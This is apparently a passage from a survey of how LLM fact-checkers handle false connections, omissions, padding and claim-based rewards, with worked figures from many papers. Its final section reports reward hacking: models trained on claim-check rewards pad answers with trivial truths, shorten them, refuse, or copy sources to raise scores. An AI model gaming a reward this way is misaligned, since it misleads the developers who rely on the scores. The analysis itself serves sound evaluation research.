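A general checker can't choose its questions, so its router needs a "no tool" option. Without one, the router would probably send the causal claim about the lights to a search engine, where a council press release could make it look supported. The checker can still check the parts that a tool can verify, such as the two burglary counts and the installation date, as long as it reports those results separately from the causal claim.

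## Texts that connect true claims falsely

The sentence "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth" connects two true claims with a false "because". A planet's rotation depends on factors such as the angular momentum it gained as it formed, and not directly on its mass. A checker that splits the sentence into two claims will find evidence for both and give it a perfect score. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of long answers that contain many such mistakes, built to test whether checkers notice them.

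They started with 36 topics, from astronomy to law, and collected 30 questions on each that call for an explanation. For each question, GPT-4o wrote ten true and ten false claims, joined some of them into at least two faulty statements, and worked these statements into an answer of about 800 words. Some of the statements join true claims wrongly, as in the Mars sentence, while others also contain a false claim. The collection covers four kinds of relation:

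- causal (3,358 statements), where one claim is the cause or result of another;
- conditional (1,551), where one claim holds if another does;
- temporal (473), where events happen in a certain order or at the same time;
- concessive (324), where one claim holds although another seems to conflict with it.

Three graduate students with fact-checking experience labelled all 5,706 statements, including some that GPT-4o had added without being told to. Two labelled each answer independently and agreed 92% of the time, and the third settled the disagreements. They judged that the relation failed in 4,429 statements and held in the other 1,277.

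Xie and colleagues' checker, LoRe-Factcheck, scores each sentence for ordinary factual precision. It also uses GPT-4o to detect whether the sentence contains one of the four relations. If it does, five language models read the top three search results and vote on whether the relation holds, which gives a second score. The final score is the average of the two, so the Mars sentence gets 100 for its claims, 0 for its connection and 50 overall. A sentence without a relation keeps its precision score.

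The table compares LoRe-Factcheck with three standard checkers: SAFE, VeriScore and FactCheck-GPT (from Wang and colleagues). The last two columns come from a smaller test on 50 statements from the political fact-checking site PolitiFact.

| Checker | Score, model-written answers | Relations noticed | Score, PolitiFact | Relations noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 93.0 | 3.2% | 58.4 | 40% |
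| VeriScore | 93.3 | 1.0% | 60.8 | 22% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 89.2 | 1.0% | 57.7 | 52% |
| LoRe-Factcheck | 59.2 | 80.5% | 40.5 | 94% |

The standard checkers don't report relations between claims, so Xie and colleagues estimated the figures by looking for connections among the claims the checkers extracted. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that bats use echolocation mainly at night, since echolocation involves sending out sound and interpreting the echoes. SAFE split this into four true claims about bats and echoes, none of which included the "since".

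LoRe-Factcheck's lower score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a checker can give these texts a low score without judging them well. When LoRe-Factcheck identified the right type of relation, its verdict on whether the relation held was correct 73.7% of the time. A checker that rejected every relation would be correct on 77.6% of all the labelled statements, because GPT-4o had planted errors, and it would score the answers even lower than 59. The comparison isn't exact, since the two percentages cover slightly different sets of statements.

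The equal weighting of claims and connections is also arbitrary. On LoRe-Factcheck, the answers scored 89 for their claims alone and 59 overall. If connections had counted for a fifth of the overall score instead of half, it would have been about 77.

Another limit is that GPT-4o wrote the answers, looked for the relations in them and cast one of the five votes. Some errors are also less clear than others. One example in GPT-4o's instructions treats it as a mistake to say that Venus rotates slowly because a planet's formation mainly determines its rotation. That explanation is incomplete, but not everyone would call it false.

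The PolitiFact results suggest that the problem is less extreme outside constructed texts. The standard checkers missed 48% to 78% of the relations in the PolitiFact statements, compared with at least 96% in the model-written answers. Perhaps political statements are more often about a cause, so an extractor keeps the cause as a claim. The same checkers gave the PolitiFact statements scores of only 58 to 61, so many of the individual claims lacked support. False connections in real misinformation may often come with false claims that an ordinary check can catch, but 50 statements chosen for their logic can't show how often.

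### True events in a misleading order

A text can suggest a false cause without using a word like "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she then goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing with John first, readers will probably think it provoked the violence, and may blame Amy, even though every event in the retelling happened.

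The MontageLie collection contains 1,303 cases based on summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o mini split each accurate summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new version one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the ones before it. The cases have four levels of difficulty, based on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. In the easiest versions, 80% to 90% of the pairs are reversed, and in the hardest, only 5% to 15% are. Two people reviewed 200 of the reordered texts and found that nearly all had changed the meaning while keeping the events intact.

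A checker receives the original script or book text and scores how well a summary agrees with it. The table gives the AUC, the percentage chance that the checker scores a random accurate summary above a random reordered one. Guessing would give 50. All three methods use GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Easiest | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
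| Reading the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore does no better than guessing, and a stronger model would not help much, because the accurate summary and the reordered one contain the same events. Even a perfect checker of separate events would rate both as fully accurate. Stronger models can do better at judging the whole text, as they did in these tests. Of the five Qwen3 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, the smallest scored 50.90 and the largest 63.49. Current models are much stronger than these and may do considerably better.

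DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, adds a check of the order. It separates claims about events from descriptions that don't depend on time, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks both kinds against the source. It then sorts the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the summary, and compares the results:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events)

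DoveScore = α × (share of event claims that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct)

Here α is the share of all claims that concern events. Suppose a retelling of the story about Amy has three events and one description, all correct, but gives the order of events as outing, violence, breakup. The outing should come after the other two events, so two of the three pairs are in the wrong order and the order score is one third. DoveScore is then 0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1, or 50%, while FActScore would be 100%.

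With the order check, the average AUC was nearly 15 points higher than FActScore's, but only about one point higher than when the same model read the whole text. On the hardest level, reading the whole text did slightly better. DoveScore's clearer advantage is that its separate scores show whether the facts or their order caused a low result.

Counting reversed pairs is also only a rough measure of how misleading an order is. In a story of 20 events, swapping two neighbouring ones reverses one pair out of 190, so the order score stays above 99% even if the swap makes an effect look like a cause. A correct order can still suggest a false cause, as with the street lights and the fall in burglary. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes event order as one measure added to what is still a flat list of facts, which can't express how the facts fit together.

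### Retellings by newer models

Models can also distort connections when nobody is trying to mislead. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite about 2,000 news articles, both as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator. For each text, the two models that hadn't written it looked for six kinds of distortion. Three of these concern responsibility: removing the person who did something, swapping perpetrator and victim, and weakening the link between a cause and its effect. For example, changing "died from the shelling" to "there was shelling, and there were deaths" weakens the causal link.

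A claim-by-claim audit of 1,445 of the stories found no contradictions of the article in 562 of them. In 34.0% of those 562, at least one judge still detected a distortion of responsibility. Both judges agreed on such a distortion in only 27 stories (about 5%), so the true rate is very uncertain.

The difference between stories and summaries is clearer. Across all the articles, both judges found the same unjustified distortion of responsibility in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries. The same models wrote both forms from the same articles, so the freedom to tell a story probably explains much of the gap. These stories mostly lost a true connection rather than adding a false one, but neither mistake shows up in a list of separate claims.

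People also found these cases hard to judge. The three researchers relabelled 50 cases on which the model judges had disagreed. They were unanimous in about four in ten of the cases where the models had disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred, but in only about one in ten where the disagreement was about whether the narrator's point of view justified the change. One researcher accepted almost all of these changes as the narrator's choice, while another saw most as distortions.

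### Two people with the same name

Claims can also be connected falsely when they seem to describe one person but are about several. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by Meta's Llama. It gave the birth year of one Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936, and the date of death of another, an American football figure who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, but no Dick Hanley lived from 1936 to 1970.

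Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, *D-FActScore*, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against that page alone. If the best match for the Hanley biography is the swimmer's page, the date of death fails the check. If a biography clearly separates two people, its claims form two groups and its score is not lowered for covering both.

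To test this, they collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models five passages about each name, often describing more than one person, and asked for a biography. People then labelled 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give the average number of people a reader would think each biography describes and the average number it really describes.

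| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The correction changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Llama beats Tulu on FActScore because it copies sentences accurately from the passages, but it falls behind on D-FActScore because it mixes people up more often. ChatGPT usually makes clear that it is describing different people.

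The models date from 2023, and every name tested was ambiguous, so mixed biographies would be rarer in ordinary use. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the human scores but scored them up to eight points higher. The grouping was reliable, since the automatic count of people a reader would see was within 0.1 of the human average for every model.

D-FActScore succeeds partly because its task is simpler than judging causes. Once the checker knows which claims belong together, it only has to ignore evidence about other people. Careful decontextualisation could have a similar effect. If every claim about Hanley included "the swimmer born in 1936", a search would be more likely to show that the date of death belongs to someone else. Chiang and Lee point out that their method doesn't cover false causes. It would accept a sentence saying that Tokyo has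 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

### Treating the connection as a claim

One solution is to extract the connection as another claim. The Mars sentence would then have a third claim, "Mars rotates slower than Earth because it has less mass", and its factual precision would fall from 100% to 67%. VeriFact, Liu and colleagues' system for repairing SAFE's extraction, does this for connections of time and cause.

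VeriFact first looks for words in the answer that none of the extracted claims contain. In the answer about the gold price, for example, SAFE had dropped the word "making", which linked a cause to its effect. If the missing words express a connection, VeriFact's repair stage adds that connection as a claim. On the difficult answers used to test VeriFact, this reduced missing connections from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer, so more than half remained.

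Larger claims also help preserve connections. VERIFY extracts about 18 claims per answer, compared with VeriFact's 32, and missed only 0.51 connections per answer. A longer claim is more likely to keep a connecting word such as "because", but an error within it is harder to locate.

After extracting a connection, a checker still has to judge it correctly, and pages that confirm the mass and rotation of Mars but not the connection could mislead a careless one. Even with five models voting, LoRe-Factcheck was right about only 77% of causal relations and 65% of concessive ones. It accepted the statement that seasonal temperature differences would completely disappear if the Earth's axis weren't tilted. That is roughly right, but "completely" is too strong.

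A formal entailment check would reject the Mars sentence, but it would also reject many good explanations, because a cause often doesn't logically guarantee its effect.

Correctly judging a connection false may also barely change the score. SAFE extracted about 24.5 claims per answer, and Liu and colleagues' annotators found that it missed an average of 1.24 connections. If all the extracted claims were true and all the missed connections false, adding the connections would lower factual precision only from 100% to about 95%. Yet the false connection may be the main point, as in the burglary answer, so a checker should report it separately.

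Implied connections are harder to detect because the text may contain no words for them. If a chatbot writes "The town installed street lights in 2024. Burglary fell by 25% that year", the two claims already include every important word, so VeriFact's search for missing words finds nothing. LoRe-Factcheck has a similar weakness even within a sentence. In one statement, only the word "meanwhile" linked faster coral bleaching to falling fish numbers. The annotators read this as implying a cause, but the checker treated the two as separate observations.

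A checker could test every pair of claims for an implied connection, but an answer with 40 claims has 780 pairs. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about eight false alarms. It could also miss implications that depend on three or more claims.

A language model can also read the whole answer, write down what a reader would conclude, and check that conclusion as a claim. But the model may make the same mistake as the reader. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that 12 of 14 models accepted rumours in more than 65% of trials when true posts only suggested them.

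DoveScore and D-FActScore can catch some implied connections because each is designed for one specific kind. DoveScore treats a story as implying an order of events, and D-FActScore requires claims that appear to be about one person to all fit the same real person. A checker can compare the order of events and the person's identity with a source. But a source often doesn't show whether one event caused another, and readers may disagree about whether the text implied a cause at all. A chatbot that mentions the street lights next to the fall in burglary may be suggesting an explanation or just listing two things that happened that year.

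## Omission, relevance and statements that are true but misleading

A text can be a half-truth without stating any false connection. If the chatbot answers the question about the street lights by reporting the 25% fall in burglary but omits the larger fall in nearby towns without new lights, the resident wrongly infers that the lights reduced burglary.

### What a reader adds to a true answer

The philosopher Paul Grice studied how people understand more than a speaker states. He called the extra meaning an *implicature*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* (2005) defines as something meant or suggested that is distinct from what is said. Grice thought that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them. An encyclopedia entry, *Conversational Implicature*, lists the four maxims that he expected cooperative speakers to follow:

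- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The resident can use these maxims without noticing. The question was about the lights, so the resident assumes that the fall in burglary has something to do with them (Relation). The resident also assumes that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it if towns without new lights had done better (Quantity), and concludes that the lights probably worked. None of this follows logically from the reply, and the chatbot could have added "but it fell further elsewhere" without contradicting itself, so an entailment check will never produce the resident's conclusion.

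Factual precision measures something close to Quality, but not the other three maxims. The reordered stories in the previous section mislead because readers expect events in order, an expectation that falls under Manner. Quantity covers both faults in this section, since an answer can violate it by leaving out something important or adding unnecessary material.

### Paltering

People also mislead each other this way on purpose. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines *paltering* as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. The paper distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which means staying silent. In one example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate and is negotiating her offer. The recruiter tells her, truthfully, that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest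 had interviews. She will probably think someone else could take the job.

The research consisted of two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants according to Time. Among experienced negotiators on a Harvard Business School course, 52% admitted to paltering, the NZ Herald reports. That figure doesn't show how often they do it.

In the experiments, negotiators who paltered, or misled others with true statements, got results similar to those of negotiators who lied outright. They gained more than negotiators who told the truth, but their talks were more likely to fail. Palterers thought their behaviour was more ethical than lying because their statements were true. Once their targets learned the truth, they judged paltering and lying almost equally harshly. Targets also judged paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question than when it was unprompted.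 Most chatbot answers respond to a direct question, but these experiments can't show whether people judge software as they judge a negotiator.

One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of data fraud in other papers, and her collaborators published details of who had collected the data for their joint work. On the Many Co-Authors page for this paper, three of her four co-authors said she was involved in collecting data for one pilot study but none of the six experiments, and the fourth didn't know.

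Paltering requires an intention to mislead, which a checker cannot determine from the text alone. A chatbot may leave out the neighbouring towns only because its search didn't find them, and the resident is left with the same false belief. Detection systems therefore mostly look for what the text leaves out by comparing it with a fuller account of the same subject.

### Finding what is missing

The task is easiest when a person has already written down what the text leaves out. In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) worked with about 12,800 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. They merged the ratings into true, half-true and false, and used the justification that came with each rating as the fuller context.

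An entailment model cut each justification to at most two sentences. It kept the sentence that most clearly supported or contradicted the statement. It also kept the one it most confidently rated as doing neither, because a hidden detail often doesn't contradict what the speaker said. For example, a speaker may truthfully say that a census requires electronic gadgets but omit that the government will provide them. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached an F1 of 0.82 when trained on the shortened justifications and 0.72 when trained on the full ones.

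The trained model recognised 408 of the 481 half-truths in the test, but it also labelled 96 of the 460 true statements as half-true. (The paper's table appears to swap the headings for correct labels and model labels, because the row totals match the number of statements with each correct label.) These results depend heavily on the fact-checkers' work. One shortened justification begins with the statement that an advertisement exaggerates, so the model only had to recognise an explanation a person had already given.

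Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, removed that help. Their collection, MM-Misleading, has 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture, and the article behind each preview provides the fuller context. A language model first wrote down what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, then from the whole article. A preview counted as misleading if the difference substantially changed the reader's view of the event. The collection includes only previews on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 agreed, and half of them are misleading. Three people checked the 1,000 test cases, and the labels matched their judgements in more than 94% of cases.

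| Model | Misleading previews found | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard (Qwen3-VL-8B with further training) | 88% | 16% |

OMGuard, Li and colleagues' own model, writes both interpretations before it decides. It found the largest share of the misleading previews, but its false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. If 100 previews in a batch of 1,000 were misleading, OMGuard would flag 88 of them along with 144 of the 900 fair ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong. The agreement filter also removed the doubtful cases, which a real system would have to judge.

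A model sorted the misleading previews into five categories and classified 67% of them as mainly missing background or conditions. A few extra words can often supply these. OMGuard, which could add up to three words to a headline, detected and repaired 75% of the misleading previews. The success rate fell to 17% when the rewriting model was given only the verdict that a preview was misleading, without an explanation of what was missing.

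A chatbot's answer comes with no full article to compare it with, so a checker has to find a fuller account itself. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes OmiGraph, which looks for similar news from the days before a post appeared (three days in the paper's example). It splits the post and the news into segments. For each pair of segments, a language model decides whether the post omits something and suggests a motive, such as playing down the politics behind an event. A neural network combines these suggestions with the output of an ordinary misinformation detector.

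On English and Chinese social media posts, adding OmiGraph raised the detectors' F1 by 5.4% on average and their accuracy by 5.3%. With BERT as the detector, F1 on the English posts rose from 71.1 to 75.3. But F1 still reached 74.2 when a language model, guided by a list of common types of omission, made up the missing context instead of retrieving any news. Almost three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on retrieving real news. The posts are also labelled only as real or fake, so a correct verdict doesn't show that OmiGraph found an omission that misled anyone.

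Genuine news also leaves things out. In a sample of 500 items in each language, a language model sorted the omissions into eight types. Fake items more often left out comparisons and the views of people affected, while real news more often simplified complex issues. Fake items less often left out who was responsible or how serious a risk was, perhaps because blame and alarm attract readers. The fault in the street-light answer is a missing comparison, but that type of omission is at most weak evidence of deception.

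Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, try to state the missing fact itself. For each post, their system retrieves three articles from the preceding week. A small Llama model then takes each sentence in the post and writes a short phrase naming a fact that is in an article but missing from the sentence, or reports that there is none. In the paper's main example, a post describes a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. The system identifies two missing facts, that only two officers were on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings.

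The reported F1 is 78.6 on the English posts and 88.7 on the Chinese ones, 2.56 and 2.84 points above OmiGraph. Replacing the written facts with plain links between sentences and articles lowered the score by about three points, so the wording seems to help. The comparison with other systems is doubtful. The paper reuses OmiGraph's published scores and reports rerunning the other detectors, but nearly all of those detectors' scores and standard deviations match OmiGraph's table to the fourth decimal place, which is very unlikely for new runs. The reported English accuracy of 80.8% also doesn't fit the paper's own F1 scores, which imply about 78.7%.

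### Padding an answer with true claims

The opposite fault, saying too much, is easier to detect because the surplus claims are in the text. If six of an answer's ten claims have support, its factual precision is 60%. Adding ten trivial truths raises it to 16 out of 20, or 80%, and adding thirty raises it to 36 out of 40, or 90%. The answer still contains the same four unsupported claims, and the reader now has to find the useful claims among the padding.

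Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how much padding can change a factuality score. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of obvious statements or repetitions. They then scored the texts with FActScore, with and without Core, a filter that selects which claims count. (The next section covers models that learn to pad because a claim checker rewards them.)

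| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher on FActScore than Mistral's ordinary biographies by writing almost nothing of substance. It did badly when it repeated facts instead, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it. Jiang and colleagues also falsified some claims in a biography and then added padding. With enough padding, the falsified version scored higher than the original on FActScore. This never happened with Core.

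Core gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is:

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given only obvious facts about the subject)

The obvious facts are statements such as "this is a person" or "this person is famous". With natural logarithms, a claim that is 95% likely given those facts has a weight of about 0.05, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of about 4.6. Core then chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight, provided no chosen claim entails another. It leaves out claims that the obvious facts entail. Factual precision is the share of the chosen claims that have support. In the example above, Core would ideally remove the ten trivial truths and return the score to 60%.

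The weights also stop a model from raising its score by asserting every possibility. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, and the checker splits this into two claims, one of them must be true, so precision is 50%. Core keeps the combined claim whole because it is far more surprising than its parts, so the score is zero.

A surprising claim can still be irrelevant. The claim that the town lies on a river, for example, is neither obvious nor repeated, so it would pass Core's basic filter. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional check in which a language model judges whether each sentence is relevant and drops the claims from irrelevant sentences.

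### Claims that matter more than others

Even after removing padding, a checker counts the remaining claims equally. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested the effect of this on 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each, then produced one version without the most important piece of information and another with that information falsified. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, one version omitted the sentence naming the Apache, and the other named the Sioux instead.

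In their VITAL measures, GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, whether or not it is true. The main measures count only the vital claims. A version that weights all the claims by rank is in an appendix because it assumes that each claim matters more than the one ranked below it. For recall, GPT-4o makes a separate list of vital facts from source documents and checks whether the answer includes them. The table gives the results for questions with a single right answer.

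| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims with support | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital facts that the answer includes | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers that lack any vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Removing the key fact slightly raised FActScore. Counting only vital claims made a falsified fact much easier to detect but didn't help detect a missing one, because a missing claim can't be labeled. Only the measures that start from an outside list changed much when the fact was removed. Even those flagged more than half of the original answers, so they are better for comparing two versions than for deciding whether a single answer is complete.

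On open-ended requests, such as "tell me about George Washington", 87% of the original answers and 91% of the versions with a fact removed lacked something vital. GPT-4o listed nearly ten vital facts for a typical such request. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation.

### Measuring what an answer covers

In F1@K, the measure introduced with SAFE, K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer:

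precision = S ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is zero if S is zero. Here is the padding example with K set to 20, followed by an answer with only the six supported claims.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six supported claims out of ten | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| The same answer with ten trivial truths added | 80% | 80% | 80% |
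| Only the six supported claims | 100% | 30% | 46% |

Padding raises precision by a third but doubles F1@20, because each trivial true claim also counts towards recall. The short answer without errors scores barely half as much as the padded one. A smaller K would raise the short answer's score, but Liu and colleagues object that any fixed K will be too low for some questions and too high for others.

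The FactRBench benchmark uses a list of reference facts for each question. For each of 649 questions that people had put to chatbots, the list contains every supported claim from the answers of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. For each of another 447 questions, from specialist Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, it contains the claims from popular human answers. An answer's recall is the share of the listed facts that it includes. The benchmark leaves out questions with many equally good answers, such as one asking for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

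These lists can reveal an evasive answer. Asked why English isn't the official language of the United States even though official documents use it, Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country has no federally mandated official language. The answer had 100% precision, but its recall was 34% because it never explained why.

Recall depends heavily on who writes the list. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on questions with model-written lists and 17% on those with human-written lists, while its precision was similar on both (85% and 81%). GPT-4o had contributed to the model-written lists, but that explains only a small part of the gap, because recall also fell from 67% to 17% for Mistral's largest model, which had not contributed. The Reddit questions may also have been harder, but models probably tend to mention the same things and leave out what people would add.

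The lists also weight all their facts equally, and they average more than 60 facts per answer. No sensible reply to a resident's question would include so many. *MAD-Fact* (2025) instead gives a reference fact more weight the more often a group of strong models mentions it, much as Nenkova and Passonneau weighted a unit by the number of human summaries that contained it. Agreement is a reasonable guide to what is central, but if no model mentions the neighbouring towns, their figures get no weight.

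### Whether omission can be checked claim by claim

A checker can do part of the work of detecting omissions one claim at a time. Once someone has written down a possible omission, such as "burglary fell by 30% in nearby towns", the checker can look for evidence of it and test whether the answer includes it. For some questions, experts can list the facts an answer should include before anyone asks. For example, an answer about how much of a painkiller to take should give the daily maximum, whoever the reader is.

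Deciding whether a fact belongs on the list is different because it depends on the question. If the resident had asked only how much burglary changed in the year the lights went up, the same reply could leave out the neighbouring towns without misleading anyone. The claims, their verdicts and the missing fact are identical in both cases, so any rule for combining the verdicts gives the same result for both.

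How much an omission matters also depends on the rest of the answer. If the chatbot had added that one town's figures can't show whether lights prevent burglary, the missing comparison would matter much less. The caveat would cancel the misleading implication without supplying the comparison. A checker that marked the reply down for every missing reference fact would give no credit for this improvement.

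Checking for omissions therefore requires judging the whole answer against the question, and Li and colleagues' work on news previews suggests a way to do this. As with implied connections, a model would write down what the resident is likely to conclude from the answer. A second model, which hasn't seen the answer, would research the question and write its own conclusion. If the two conclusions differed, the system would look for the facts that explain the difference and check each one in the usual way.

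The independent research takes a lot of work, since it amounts to answering the question again. But it is needed, because searching only for the answer's own claims would return the town's police statistics and the council's records, and not necessarily anything about other towns. The second model could also overlook the same fact as the first. And the system would have to guess who is reading, because a statistician would ask about the neighbouring towns before believing the answer, while most residents probably wouldn't.

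## Training models with claim checks as the reward

Developers can use claim verdicts to train a model as well as to grade it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes the better answers more likely. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7. The first answer's *advantage*, its reward minus the average, is 0.2, so the model becomes more likely to write similar answers and less likely to write answers like the last two. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the results below, usually divides the advantage by the spread of the rewards as well. It applies the same advantage to every word of an answer, so a false claim in an above-average answer also becomes more likely.

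A flaw that barely matters when a claim check is used for measurement can ruin it as a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without the improvement it was meant to encourage. Models trained on claim checks have done this by adding filler, writing very little, refusing to answer, and copying their sources.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

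Training a model to reason can make its facts worse. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that the factual precision of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, was 10 and 13 percentage points below that of comparable models without reasoning training. They suspect the cause is that this training concentrates on mathematics and code. Their own reward uses VeriScore to count an answer's claims, T, and its supported claims, F:

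reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the added 1 also favours longer answers, since one correct claim on its own earns 1/2 and nine correct claims earn 9/10. The second term is meant to stop the model from writing only a few safe facts, and its logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the last.

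The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. In an early experiment without it, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law.

VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six test collections. They used GPT-4o to judge how often each trained model's answer was better than the original model's.

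| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

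Rewarding precision and detail without relevance gave the highest precision but the lowest win rate, because the model added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to the precision reward raised the win rate to 54.4% and still left precision 23.1 points above the original model's. With a heavy weight on detail, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell below 50% again.

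The relevance term adds at most 0.1, which isn't always enough to offset the gain from padding. Suppose the checker rejects the claim that the lights cut burglary, leaving four of the burglary answer's five claims supported. With no weight on detail, the answer scores 4/6, or 0.67, which rises to 0.77 if the judge prefers it. Adding five true claims about the town's river would raise the first term to 9/11, or 0.82, so the padded answer would score higher even without the 0.1. Dropping the claim about the lights would score 4/5 plus 0.1, or 0.9, but it would produce the half-truth that reports the fall in burglary and leaves out the neighbouring towns.

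Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models to run VeriScore in training and in the final test, which reduces the risk that the trained model only learned to score well with one checker. But VeriScore's method was the same in both, and no people checked the answers.

### When the sources are in the prompt

A model that answers from supplied documents has an easier way to raise its score. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, gave models a question with several passages and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages support. A sentence copied from a passage nearly always has support. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, *s*_c is the share of copied sentences with support and *s*_a is the same share for the model's own sentences, then:

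reward = *s*_a + ρ × (*s*_c − *s*_a)

Suppose the passages support 98% of the sentences a model copies from them and 90% of the sentences it writes itself. The model scores 94% if it copies half its sentences and 98% if it copies them all, so copying more raises its score without making its own writing more reliable.

The table shows the effect on Qwen3.5-9B, tested on the ASQA question set. "Copied" is the share of words that fall in exact matches of at least five words. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

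| Training | Reward | Copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
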